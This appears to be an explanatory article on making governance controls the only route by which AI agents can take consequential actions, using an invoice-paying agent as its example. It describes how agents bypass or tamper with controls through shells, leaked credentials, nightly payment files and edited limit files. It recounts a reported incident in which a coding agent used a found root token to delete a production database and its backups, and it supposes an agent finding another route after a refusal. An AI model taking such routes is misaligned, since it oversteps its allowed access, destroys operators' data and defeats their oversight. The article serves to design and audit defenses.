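# Non-bypassable mediation: making a governance control the only route to a consequential AI action

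## What it means for a control to be the only route

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by operating other software. It can pay an invoice, delete a customer record or send a document outside the company. Organizations that deploy agents usually place a check in front of such actions. This check, often called a governance control, determines whether a proposed action may take effect. It may be a set of fixed rules, a second model or a person who approves requests.

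A governance control can protect only against actions that pass through it. If an agent can make a payment some other way, even carefully written rules won't affect that payment. A control is non-bypassable when the agent has no other way to take the action. The idea comes from work on shared military computers about half a century before AI agents, and recent writing on agents still uses the definitions from that time. Applying them to an agent takes some care, mainly because an agent can write and run new programs while it works, and any of those programs may be able to reach the outside world without going through the control.

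### How an agent's action reaches the outside world

A language model produces text, and a surrounding program turns some of that text into action by picking out the tool calls and running them. A tool call is a structured request for software to act on the model's behalf. It names a tool and supplies arguments, such as a payee and an amount. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes the ordinary working cycle as a loop in which the agent reasons, calls a tool, reads the answer and reasons again.

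Suppose a company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. An invoice arrives by email, and the model reads it and generates a tool call requesting a payment of 4,200 euros to a supplier. The surrounding program passes the call to a payment tool, which presents the company's bank credential (a secret string that the bank accepts as proof of authority) and instructs the bank to pay. The money leaves the account, and a confirmation comes back. The protected effect is the money leaving the account, because that is the change outside the agent that the company wants to govern. Until then, the company can discard the whole exchange and lose almost nothing.

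*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides the loop more finely, into seven points: forming a plan, retrieving context, selecting a tool, generating its arguments, committing the action, returning the output and writing the audit record. Other divisions are possible, but the commit point matters in any of them because it is where the call crosses the system's boundary. Until then, the action can be stopped within the system. Afterwards, somebody has to undo it, which for a bank transfer may mean asking the recipient to send the money back.

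Mediation is a check that happens before the commit point and can stop the action. *AgentBouncer* (2026) applies mediation in this sense to coding agents: software intercepts and evaluates an operation before the operating system executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect.

Mediation involves two jobs, which engineers often give to separate components. A decision point judges whether the proposed action should go ahead. At the invoice company, it would compare the call with the purchase orders, the register of approved suppliers and a limit of, say, 10,000 euros. An enforcement point holds the call until that decision is made, then lets it proceed or stops it. Tallam's architecture also separates these jobs, with one layer that decides and four (network, identity, endpoint and data) that enforce the decision. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a preprint from a security company,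 Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) distinguish the power to reach a policy decision from the power of veto, because a negative decision blocks nothing unless it controls what happens downstream. They add that a veto works only on the path it governs. Whether an agent can get around a control therefore depends mostly on where the enforcement points are placed.

A tool call is not inherently an agent's only way to act. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) compares it with the system call, which an ordinary program uses to ask the core of the operating system to open a file or send data. The system call is the only legal interface to that core, so a check placed there applies to every program. By contrast, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, defines how the two communicate, but the paper points out that it does not define execution guarantees. If an agent is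 meant to make payments only through a payment tool but also has a shell, a tool that runs any command it receives, it may be able to make them through the shell instead.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the standard account of a check that nobody can get around. It is the report of a panel working for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Earlier defenses had tried to keep outsiders away from the machine. The panel assumed that the malicious user already had legitimate access, so the defense had to be in whatever controlled the running of programs. An AI agent is in much the same position as that user, because it has a real account and real work to do.

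Anderson's proposal was the reference monitor. Under this concept, every reference that a program makes to another program, to data or to a device has to pass a check against a list of authorized types of reference. The hardware and software that implement the concept must meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test it, and to be sure that the analysis and tests are complete.

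The requirement of constant invocation is the one most closely related to bypass. Anderson noted that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. If a company exempts the invoice agent's shell from checking, the shell in effect becomes part of the payment control, and a shell that runs arbitrary commands cannot meet those requirements.

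The report applied the requirements to a system of its day, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But a program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write data, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the supervisor itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and several successful penetration exercises had shown that it could be tampered with.

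Anderson also made clear that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified the user, the equipment is physically secure, communications are properly protected and the hardware works.

Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles, two of which apply here. Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also gives designers reason to distrust any shortcut that relies on a remembered approval, because the authority behind that approval may have changed. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply this last point to agents, insisting on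 a check at each access attempt, not only the first. For example, an agent approved to make one payment to a supplier on Monday must be checked again before making another on Tuesday.

The other principle, fail-safe defaults, tells designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. An action that no rule covers should meet a refusal. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument turns on how mistakes come to light. A faulty rule in a system of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. A faulty rule in a system of prohibitions tends to allow something, and in normal use nobody may notice. (What should happen when the control itself is down, and whether it then "fails open" and lets actions through, is a related but separate design choice.)

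### Non-bypassability as a property of a graph

To check whether a system follows the design rule of complete mediation, one can draw it as a graph, *G*. The nodes are components and protected effects, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first can cause an action in the second. Deleting the control, *c*, and every arrow into or out of it leaves the graph *G* − *c*. The control is non-bypassable for the set of protected effects, *E*, if *G* − *c* contains no path from the agent's nodes, *A*, to any member of *E*.

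Ciliberto and colleagues include in the set *A* every process that runs for the agent: the model, the code that drives the model and any process that either of them starts. A script that the agent writes and launches is therefore still part of the agent. One must delete the control before asking what the agent can influence. Otherwise the payment tool, which the agent can influence through the control, would count as a starting point, and every control would fail the test.

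The invoice agent, for example, needs a shell to convert scanned invoices and extract their text. During testing, somebody left a copy of the bank credential in a settings file, and commands in the shell can read that file.

| From | To | Why the arrow exists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Control | Tool calls for payments go to the control |
| Control | Payment tool | The control forwards the calls it approves |
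| Payment tool | Payment at the bank | The tool holds the credential and instructs the bank |
| Agent | Shell | The agent runs commands to read and convert invoices |
| Shell | Payment at the bank | Commands can connect to the bank and can read the copy of the credential |

Deleting the control cuts the intended route. The payment tool can still pay, but the agent can no longer reach it. However, the agent can still make a payment through the shell, so the control is bypassable, no matter how rarely the agent uses the shell for anything other than converting files.

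The last arrow in the table depends on two facts together. A reviewer who looks only at the settings file will observe, correctly, that a file moves no money. A reviewer who looks only at the shell's network access will observe that the bank ignores callers without a credential. If neither draws an arrow, the diagram omits a route that exists in the system. Wu and colleagues raise this objection to ordinary reachability graphs, which cannot show that an effect needs several things together. They use a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several nodes jointly. The same difficulty arises in *Airlock* (2026), a study of how to contain harm in multi-agent systems. *Airlock* shows that under certain conditions the best set of containment measures corresponds to a minimum cut, the set of connections with the lowest total weight whose removal separates a source from a target. It lists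 effects that require several credentials among the cases that violate those conditions.

For a system as small as the invoice agent, the simple graph is enough if the analyst draws an arrow from every component that could cause the effect using everything it might obtain, including anything the agent could bring it from elsewhere. A browser tool with network access but no credential would also need an arrow to the bank, because the agent can copy the credential from the shell into the browser.

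A similar incident occurred in April 2026, by the account of the founder of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car rental firms. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched unrelated files, found an access token with root-level rights and, with one command, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage. The agent's task did not call for access to the production database, but the token gave it a route there.

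An arrow can sometimes be removed without removing a component. The invoice company could do this by moving the copy of the credential out of the shell's reach, by blocking the shell's connection to the bank, or by having the bank require a grant, a short-lived authorization for one exact payment. Some arrows that avoid the control also do not matter. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agent may safely keep direct access to a service as long as nothing it can do there violates the required properties. If the file held a credential that could only read the account balance, the shell could still reach the bank but could not make a payment. The end points of the graph should therefore be effects rather than whole systems.

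A claim that a control is non-bypassable has to specify which effects it covers. The company might close every unchecked route to a payment and still leave the agent free to send its suppliers' bank details to a stranger. Wu and colleagues call a boundary non-bypassable only if there is at least one feasible way to produce the effect and every feasible way passes through the boundary. Without the first condition, any control on payments would count as non-bypassable whenever a broken bank connection made payments impossible.

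The result also holds only for the graph as drawn. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which presents a gate for agent frameworks, guarantees that every execution has the properties the gate enforces if every operation with outside effects waits for the gate to release it. The paper states that this condition is met by operational means and is not proved. It seems right to read most claims of this kind as conditional in the same way, since the main difficulty is usually showing that nothing bypasses the gate, not proving the theorem about it.

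### Coverage, correctness, integrity and logging

A company that says its agent's payments "go through a control" might mean that every payment is checked, that the check gives the right answers, that nobody can alter the check, or only that payments are recorded. The invoice agent example shows how much these claims differ.

Suppose the control would refuse every fraudulent payment and approve every proper one. An invoice arrives with text that steers the model toward paying an unknown account, and the agent makes the payment through the shell. The same thing can happen without an attacker if the control refuses a payment and the model, still trying to finish its task, finds another way to make it. In both cases the bank receives a valid credential and pays. Better rules would not have prevented either payment, because the request that reached the bank never went through the control.

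Now suppose that the company has removed the copy of the credential and that no other unchecked route to a payment remains. A forged invoice arrives that names a registered supplier, matches an open purchase order and is for an amount below the limit, but gives the forger's bank account number. The rules cover the name, the order and the amount but not the account number, so the control approves the payment and the money goes to the forger. Under Wu and colleagues' classification, this would count as correctly mediated execution, since the payment passed through the boundary and satisfied the conditions specified for it. "Correctly" here means only that the mechanism followed its rule, which may still be a bad one. Ciliberto and colleagues, whose system requires a machine-checkable proof before each tool call, likewise concede that enforcement cannot repair an agreement whose terms are wrong.

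Some of this error may be unavoidable. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that the system invokes on all channels, and argues that if the monitor can only release or refuse, it must still either release some actions it should refuse or refuse some it should release. Whether an action is authorized often depends on where the request came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of an agent that deletes records in bulk because it took "clean up old records" as permission. Checking only whether the agent may use the deletion tool would never prevent this.

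The graph test does not detect a lack of integrity, Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the mechanism. For example, if the control keeps its 10,000-euro limit in a file that the shell can write to, the agent can raise the limit and then submit a payment of 50,000 euros, which the control will check and approve. Every payment still goes through the control, and deleting the control from the graph shows nothing wrong because the deletion also removes the arrow from the shell to the control. An analyst therefore has to examine the arrows that end at the control as well as the paths that avoid it. Wu and colleagues call this outcome improperly mediated execution and distinguish it from bypass. The distinction is useful in practice because the remedy here is to protect the control's own files rather than to close a route, as it would be for a bypass.

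A log records what happened, and people sometimes offer one as if it were a control. *AgentBouncer* distinguishes evaluating an operation before it runs from observing events in order to react afterwards. The word "mediation" can blur this distinction. Tallam uses it for a system's presence at a point in the loop, where it observes and evaluates, and reserves "enforcement" for cases in which the system blocks or changes something. In that usage, a company could truthfully report that it mediates all payments while stopping none. Saltzer and Schroeder compared recording break-ins instead of preventing them to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, where a thief can get the papers but leaves visible damage. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on this approach, because a break-in there usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the recorded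 traces.

The control's own log is also limited as evidence because it covers only the requests that reached the control. Wu and colleagues observe that a single run can contain both an attempt refused at the boundary and a successful one that avoided it. For example, the invoice company's log might show a refusal at 10:02 while the bank's statement shows the same payment at 10:03. A long history of clean entries does not help much. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that design errors that open unwanted access paths go unnoticed during normal use, because people don't normally try to use those paths.

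## Listing the protected effects and every route to them

A route that nobody has used leaves no entry in a log, so a company has to look for it deliberately. The agent's existing list of tools is the obvious place to start, but it covers only the actions that the designers had in mind. For the invoice agent, the list would include a payment tool and a shell for converting files, but it wouldn't show that the shell can also make payments.

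An inventory is more reliable if it starts from the protected effect. The analyst writes down the change or disclosure that matters, such as money leaving an account, then asks what could directly cause it, what could trigger that cause, and so on back to the agent.

### Why the search runs backwards

The direction in which people trace the routes matters only while they are still drawing the graph, because it affects which arrows they forget. Once the graph is finished, a path between the agent and the bank is the same from either end. Working forwards from a shell means imagining every program that an agent might write, whereas someone who works backwards from a bank account can begin with the ways the bank will move money. There are usually only a few: a programming interface, a website, uploaded batches of payments, standing orders and perhaps a telephone desk.

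Each of these requires some form of authority, so the next step is to find out who or what holds it. The bank can list the credentials it has issued but not the copies, so the company also has to search settings files, backups, test machines and saved browser sessions. In the PocketOS incident, nothing about the agent's task would have led a reviewer to the token used to delete the production database. A reviewer who started by asking what could delete that database would have had to account for every token with permission to do so.

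The analyst then looks at what can cause each holder to act. If a scheduled job sends payments from a file every night, anyone who can write to the file can make a payment without a credential. An administrative console lets staff act on the account without using the software that the company built for the agent. Recovery tools need separate review because they tend to have broad rights and to run when normal service is down. People belong in the inventory too. If a clerk pays whatever appears in the agent's weekly summary, the summary is part of a route to the bank.

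A branch of the search can stop when it reaches the agent, or something the agent cannot start, alter or persuade. The second stopping point depends on a judgment, which is worth recording because a later change, such as a new shared folder, can make it wrong. Working backwards cannot find routes to effects that are missing from the list.

### The invoice agent's inventory

Suppose the invoice company searches backwards from three effects: a payment, a new entry in the register of approved suppliers, and the disclosure of a supplier's bank details. It finds eight routes.

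| Protected effect | Route | Credential used | Check encountered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The agent sends a tool call through the control to the payment tool | Bank credential held by the payment tool | The control: purchase orders, supplier register, 10,000-euro limit |
| Payment | Commands in the shell connect to the bank | Copy of the bank credential in a settings file | None beyond the bank's check of the credential |
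| Payment | The agent adds a line to a file that a nightly job sends to the bank | The job's own bank credential | The job checks the file's format |
| Payment | Commands in the shell use a bank console that an administrator left signed in | The administrator's session | None after the administrator's sign-in |
| Payment | A recovery tool resends an approved payment after an outage | The payment tool's credential | None on the second sending |
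| Payment | A clerk reads the agent's summary and pays through the bank's website | The clerk's login | The clerk's judgment |
| New approved supplier | The agent updates the register to match an invoice | The agent's account on the register | None; the register keeps a record |
| Disclosure of bank details | The agent attaches a supplier list to an email reply | The company's mail account | None |

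Only the first route passes through the control. The others would have to be closed in quite different ways, which is the main reason the credential has its own column. Deleting the copy from the settings file closes the direct shell route but not the nightly job, which holds a bank credential and uses it on the agent's behalf, so the agent never handles one.

The last column should record what each check compares, because knowing only that a check exists can be misleading. When the administrator signed in to the console, the bank established who was at the keyboard, but not that anybody had ordered goods from the supplier. A clerk who looks up the purchase order performs much the same check as the control. But if the clerk relies on the agent's summary, the agent has in effect supplied both the request and the evidence for it.

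A recovery tool can bypass the control even when the agent has done nothing wrong. For example, the control approves a payment of 4,200 euros, the connection fails before the confirmation comes back, and the recovery tool sends the payment again. The company has then paid twice on one approval. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation covers recovery as well as normal operation, so the second payment needs its own check.

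The table lists the supplier register as a protected effect, but the control also checks the register before every payment. An agent that can add a supplier can change which payments the control allows, so the company may want to protect the register even if it considers a wrong entry harmless in itself.

### Governed MCP and its revised count

Son (2026), an independent researcher, tried in *Governed MCP* to count the routes by which an agent can affect an entire operating system. The paper starts from a weakness of common safety libraries, which usually run in the same process as the agent's code and with the same privileges. However strict the library's rules are, code in that process can skip the call to the library, replace its functions, or change its result before another component acts on it.

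Son therefore put the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which ordinary programs are not permitted to alter. The system, Anima OS, is experimental and written to run directly on PC hardware. Agents run in a sandbox as WebAssembly, a portable program format, and cannot address the kernel's memory. To affect anything outside the sandbox, an agent calls one of a fixed set of host functions, and the design sends these calls to a gateway in the kernel before they take effect.

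The gateway checks, in order:

- whether the request has the right form;
- whether this class of agent may use the tool;
- whether the agent is calling it too often;
- whether the arguments match known patterns of attack;
- whether a language model judges the action dangerous;
- whether the call violates any of 12 written principles.

The gateway's accuracy depends mostly on its language model. On 101 test calls that Son assembled and labeled, the full gateway stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and wrongly refused 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the model's judgment, the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed dangerous calls and false alarms) dropped from 0.789 to 0.357. The model also accounts for nearly all of the processing time, taking roughly a third of a second per call, compared with about 11 millionths of a second for everything else. This delay gives designers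 a reason to leave frequent, apparently harmless calls out of the check.

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Son claimed complete mediation at the sandbox boundary. A test program had listed 123 paths from agent to system, and a counter in the gateway had recorded a check on every one. The program built its list from the 15 host functions then available, counting each combination of argument types and each error branch that led to a side effect as a separate path.

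This method could show that no branch of a host function skipped the gateway. But it searched forward from the functions that the gateway was supposed to cover, so it could not find a route through any other interface, however many branches it generated.

In the July 2026 revision, Son withdrew the claim that there were 123 paths, all mediated, and replaced it with a measured count of 59 paths. The gateway checks 43 of them. Of the rest, three are read-only functions, seven touch no governed resource, and six reach resources without a check.

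| Interface | Checked | Unchecked: read-only or no governed resource | Unchecked: reaches resources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host functions offered to the sandbox | 15 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Tools | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| System calls | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 |
| All | 43 | 10 | 6 | 59 |

All six unchecked paths that reach resources are system calls. Judging by their names, they store and fetch data, read and write a table of saved values, and send and receive messages. Son lists them as a limitation, plans to put them behind the gateway at a later milestone, and until then limits the claim of complete mediation to the host functions and tools. It isn't clear that all six existed in April, since the operating system grew from about 86,000 to 286,000 lines of code between the two versions.

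These are one author's figures from a single start of the system, and Son notes that no outside attackers have yet tried to get around the gateway. The count covers only the operating system, and even there Son excludes some possibilities, such as agents that cooperate through shared memory. If the invoice agent ran on Anima OS, an inventory of this kind might well find the shell's connection to the bank, but it would miss the clerk or a nightly job on another machine.

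Still, the revised July count is much more useful than the April original, which showed no problems, because readers can now see which six calls to worry about.

### What a coverage percentage measures

In Governed MCP, 43 of the 59 paths are checked, or 73%. Excluding the three read-only and seven harmless paths raises the share to 43 of 49, or 88%, with no change to the operating system.

The denominator depends on uncertain classifications. Son's abstract divides the ten excluded paths into three read-only and seven harmless, while the body of the paper divides them into five of each. If the read-only paths stay in the denominator, the first division gives 43 of 52 (83%) and the second gives 43 of 54 (80%).

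The unit of counting matters at least as much. The April method counted about eight branches for each host function. Counting each of the 43 checked paths as eight branches and each of the six open ones as a single branch would give 344 of 350 branches checked, or 98%, with the same six calls still open. A total can also hide a weak interface. The gateway checks all 20 tools but only 8 of the 14 system calls that reach resources, or 57%.

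The 88% figure would equal the chance that the gateway catches a harmful action only if the action were equally likely to take any of the 49 paths and the agent made a single attempt. Neither assumption is realistic. An agent that is refused may try another path, and if it tried five different paths at random, it would have about an even chance of finding at least one of the six open ones. A real agent does not pick at random, and an attacker who knew which calls were open would need only one attempt.

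Counting attempts instead of paths does not solve the problem. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper about an authorization layer for agents, defines coverage as the share of execution attempts that either did not execute or executed with a valid authorization. This figure depends on which attempts the test included, so a route that nobody tried cannot lower it.

The percentages also give every route the same weight. In the invoice agent's table, the control covers one of six routes to a payment, or 17%. If the company closed every unchecked route except the direct connection from the shell, coverage would rise to one of two, or 50%. But the most damaging payment the agent could make would be as large as before. Only the control enforces the 10,000-euro limit, so the agent could still use the shell to send any amount the bank allows to any account it accepts. The company could also raise its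 percentage by adding 20 checked tools for formatting dates, which wouldn't make payments any safer.

A fraction of this kind is still useful for tracking work, as long as it appears with the list of paths, the exclusions and the open routes. A claim of non-bypassability, however, requires zero open routes to the effect in question.

Excluding read-only functions from mediation needs particular care, because a function that changes nothing can still return a secret. When the invoice agent reads the settings file, for example, it obtains the bank credential. Reading the supplier list is harmless until the agent attaches it to an email. In both cases the damage depends on what the agent can read and where it can send it, so being read-only doesn't make a function safe to exclude. Complete mediation applies to every access, including reads. The revised *Governed MCP* paper concludes that mediation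 is complete across all 18 host functions, but that is correct only if the three read-only ones can never return anything that needs protecting.

### Whether completeness belongs to the mechanism or the deployment

Researchers disagree about who can promise that no route is left open. Fatmi treats this completeness as part of the mechanism itself, presenting non-bypassability as one of Faramesh's architectural guarantees. Every action with an external effect must pass through the authorization layer, and "any execution path that bypasses authorization is non-conformant."

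Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. Their specification, EBL-Core, sets out what must be true before an agent's proposed action receives the authority to run. It leaves other requirements to the deployment, including complete mediation of every relevant path, exclusive control of the authority that the effect requires, and the exclusion of alternative paths. Their main enforcement result holds only for the interface that an implementer declares, and they point out that without complete mediation, an action could take another path and the result would fail.

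The two papers are more similar than this suggests. Fatmi also assumes that the layer sits on all execution paths and that the systems at the end of those paths obey its decisions. Together these assumptions rule out a bypass, and the guarantee doesn't apply to a system that violates either one, because that system does not conform. The guarantee is therefore true largely by definition, and someone still has to establish whether a particular company's system meets the assumptions.

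Under Fatmi's definition, the shell, the nightly job and the open console in the invoice agent's table would each make the company's system non-conformant. This is a strict and useful standard for accepting a system, because the company could not claim the guarantee while any of those routes remained. But the definition doesn't help the company find them. It could install the software exactly as documented and still have a forgotten credential in a settings file.

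Under EBL-Core, the payment tool's interface could conform fully while the agent paid through the shell. The conformance claim would be accurate, but the finance director would learn almost nothing from it about whether the account was safe. Wu and colleagues state this limit explicitly, including for their higher conformance levels. A buyer who sees "conformant" may wrongly assume that somebody has checked the other routes.

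EBL-Core's division seems more accurate. The copy of the credential, the nightly job and the clerk's habits are all specific to one company, and the designer of a general mechanism can't know about them. But a designer can still reasonably be expected to list every path through the product's own interfaces and to publish the ones it leaves open. Son wrote both the operating system and the gateway, and the six open system calls are gaps in the mechanism before any customer connects it to a bank.

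The company would also have less work to do if the bank enforced the check. A check in front of the payment tool leaves the company to find and close five other routes to a payment. If the bank refused any payment that lacked a valid, unused decision from the control, whether it arrived through the bank's website, batch uploads or programming interface, the check would cover all five routes, including any the company had failed to list.

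## Checks at the tool interface

The invoice company may not be able to change what its bank accepts, but it controls the software that turns the model's output into tool calls, so a check there is often the easiest to install. The check can run in a library inside the agent's process, in a hook that the agent software runs before each call, or in a separate gateway between the agent and its tools.

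Suppose the company adds a rule that a supplier added to the register within the last 90 days may not receive more than 5,000 euros in one payment. The model then reads an invoice and proposes paying 7,200 euros to a supplier added four days ago. The purchase order matches and the amount is below the general limit of 10,000 euros, so only the new rule can stop the payment.

### One payment call in three designs

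A library can intercept the call without any change to the agent's code. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that modifies the software kits of 14 agent frameworks while the program runs. When the model's answer contains a tool call, the library extracts the tool's name and arguments, sends them to a server and suspends the agent. For the payment of 7,200 euros, the server would receive the supplier and the amount, and could allow the payment, block it or hold it for a person to review.

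The AEGIS library blocked every attack in its developers' suite of 48, wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. These results cover only calls that the library intercepted. Yuan and colleagues exclude attacks that bypass it, such as a direct call to a service from code outside the modified client.

The rules are on the server, where the company can keep them away from the agent, but the code that requests a decision from the server runs in the agent's process, where other code can skip or replace it. A developer can also leave a gap by accidentally adding a tool that contacts the bank without first requesting a decision. A payment through that tool would succeed without an error. *Stop Means Stop* includes a program that searches source code for this mistake. It finds direct calls to functions that the developer has registered as having outside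 effects, but it misses functions selected while the program runs and calls inside third-party packages.

Approval steps built into agent frameworks can also fail when a framework runs several actions at once. *Stop Means Stop* tested six frameworks, five of which can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause stopped one branch of the work while parallel branches continued. If the model proposed the payment and an email to the supplier in the same step, the email could go out while a clerk was still considering the payment. With real models running the frameworks, an action took effect during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so those tasks did not expose the fault.

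In the second design, the agent software itself calls the company's code at a fixed moment. As of November 2026, the agent development kit documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a hook that runs before a tool call and receives the tool's name, its arguments and a session identifier. The hook can allow the call, deny it, ask a person or change the arguments. If several hooks return different results, a denial overrides the others. Hooks work for both built-in tools and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

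A developer can attach a hook to every tool, but Anthropic recommends targeting specific tools by name where possible. Anthropic's example stops the file-writing and file-editing tools from changing a file that holds secrets. The hook does not run if the model writes to the same file with a shell command. On Windows, the example also fails for the two tools it covers, because the rule looks for a forward slash and Windows separates folder names with a backslash.

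These hooks run in the application's own process, so whoever controls the application can change them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hooks can also be kept in settings files. According to a July 2026 version of Anthropic's guide, one setting disables all hooks except those an administrator has installed through centrally managed settings. Claude Code normally picks up edits to these files while running, so the invoice company would have to keep the hook somewhere the agent's tools cannot write to.

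For companies that need to see every file change, Anthropic suggests scanning the project folder at the end of each turn, or listing the changed files when the agent uses the shell. Both methods find changes only after they happen. That may be enough for a file the company can restore from a copy, but not for a payment.

A gateway moves the check out of the agent's process. The agent connects to the gateway, which passes approved calls to the tools. Son argues that MCP suits this design because every tool call uses the same method across frameworks, so one gateway can serve many agents. The gateway receives the same tool name and arguments as a hook would, but the agent's code cannot replace the gateway's functions. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to limit the authority that agents pass to one another, calls the gateway the "single chokepoint" for actions, but its design also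 keeps the authorization check in the service behind the gateway.

However, the gateway covers only the calls sent to it. Son points out that the MCP specification does not require the agent software to run a safety check before it calls a tool. A built-in shell need not use MCP, and a developer can connect the agent directly to a second tool server. Gateway products also differ. *GatewayBench* (2026), an evaluation of several MCP gateways, found that the gateway is critical to both the performance and the security of an agent system. Auditors therefore learn very little if a company tells them only that it has a gateway.

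### Rules about named actions

All three designs make the payment rule easy to write, because the call has separate fields for the supplier and the amount. Let *s* be the supplier, *a* the amount and *R* the register of approved suppliers. The limit *L*(*s*) is 5,000 euros if *s* joined within the last 90 days and 10,000 euros otherwise. The control allows the payment only if

*s* ∈ *R* and 0 < *a* ≤ *L*(*s*).

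For the new supplier, *L*(*s*) is 5,000 euros, so the control refuses the payment of 7,200 euros. A check on network traffic could hardly apply this rule, because the connection to the bank is encrypted, which hides the amount.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent may use and deciding whether it may make a particular call with particular values. He examined the public source code of two widely used agent frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three could restrict which tools an agent used, but by default none checked the values in a call against a policy and refused the call if the check failed.

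To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain executed it against a simulated merchant. When the same call went through ScopeGate, his own control, before execution, it failed because the account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate also blocks calls to tools that the policy does not mention and calls with amounts above a ceiling.

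A check can fail because of how the developer writes the comparison. An early version of ScopeGate let through an amount recorded as "not a number", a value used for undefined results. Testing whether that value is greater than 5,000 returns false, so a rule that refuses amounts above 5,000 does not refuse it. The formula above does, because it requires the amount to lie within a range. After the correction, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 altered calls. It also denied all 29 unauthorized calls that an attacking model produced over 40 attempts, even though the model received the reason for each refusal. Mellafe Zuvic describes these results as limited to the cases and the attacker he tried.

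The rule also needs the date the supplier joined, which the call does not contain. That date comes from the register, which the agent can edit. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent authorization rules, acknowledges a similar weakness, in which a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. By that standard, the company would have to stop the agent from changing the register or keep the joining dates somewhere the agent cannot edit.

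Checking each payment separately leaves another loophole. The agent could pay the new supplier 3,600 euros twice, and each payment would pass. The company also needs a running total for each supplier. *Agenra* supports such quotas and counts an approved attempt against the quota even if nobody knows whether the tool succeeded.

### The same payment under another name

A check at the tool interface applies to the action an agent declares in its tool call. If the agent declares a payment, a rule can use the supplier and amount. But other calls can cause the same payment without specifying either.

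| How the agent causes the payment | What the check receives | Whether the 5,000-euro rule can apply |
|---|---|---|
| It calls the payment tool | Supplier and amount | Yes |
| It runs a shell command that contacts the bank | The text of the command | Only if the text shows that the command makes a payment, to whom and for how much |
| It writes a script and runs it later | The script in one call and its file name in another | Only if the check connects the two calls |
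| It uses a browser that is signed in to the bank | A page address, some typed text or a click | Only if the check can interpret the bank's page |
| It adds a line to the nightly payment file | A file name and some text | Only if somebody has told the check what the file does |
| A program it started earlier connects to the bank | Nothing | No |

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a case study of combined defenses, describes the same difference. A guard on tool calls checks a named call or a command string before anything runs, whereas a sandbox responds when the running program tries to use a file or a network connection. The company could forbid any command that contains the bank's address, but a command could get past that rule by reading the address from a file.

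In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many violations checks on tool calls miss. They took 38 rules from software projects, such as a requirement to run the tests before saving a change to the project's history, and built five short agent runs for each. Of the 190 runs, 114 broke a rule, some directly in a tool call, some through a script, and some through a file that looked harmless. Three defenses that examined tool calls detected between 34% and 40% of the violations, and their detection rates fell almost to zero for the harmless-looking files. ActPlane, which checks actions in the operating system, detected 77% of the violations.

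The experiment clearly shows the blind spot, but the percentages depend on its design. Each kind of violation appears to have made up a third of the 114. A defense that caught every direct violation and nothing else would then score 33%, close to what the three defenses achieved. The experiment doesn't measure how often working agents take an indirect route, and ActPlane's developers also designed the comparison.

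Sending every kind of tool through the same gate is a partial remedy. Yu (2026) observes in *Metis* that an agent may be able to achieve the same effect through tools with different checks, so a gate has to report which paths it covers. Yu's software for running agents, also called Metis, uses one registry and one permission check for built-in tools, plug-ins and MCP tools. This prevents a payment plug-in from escaping a rule that applies to the payment tool, but it doesn't reveal what a script will do.

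### The assumption behind ARM's complete mediation

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a proxy that takes its name and its three requirements from Anderson's reference monitor. Chinaei designed ARM to stop leaks through refused calls. When a control refuses to let an agent read a file, the refusal may reveal that the file exists, and the agent can pass that on in an email. ARM therefore records refused calls and the sources of the agent's data, and uses both when it evaluates the next call.

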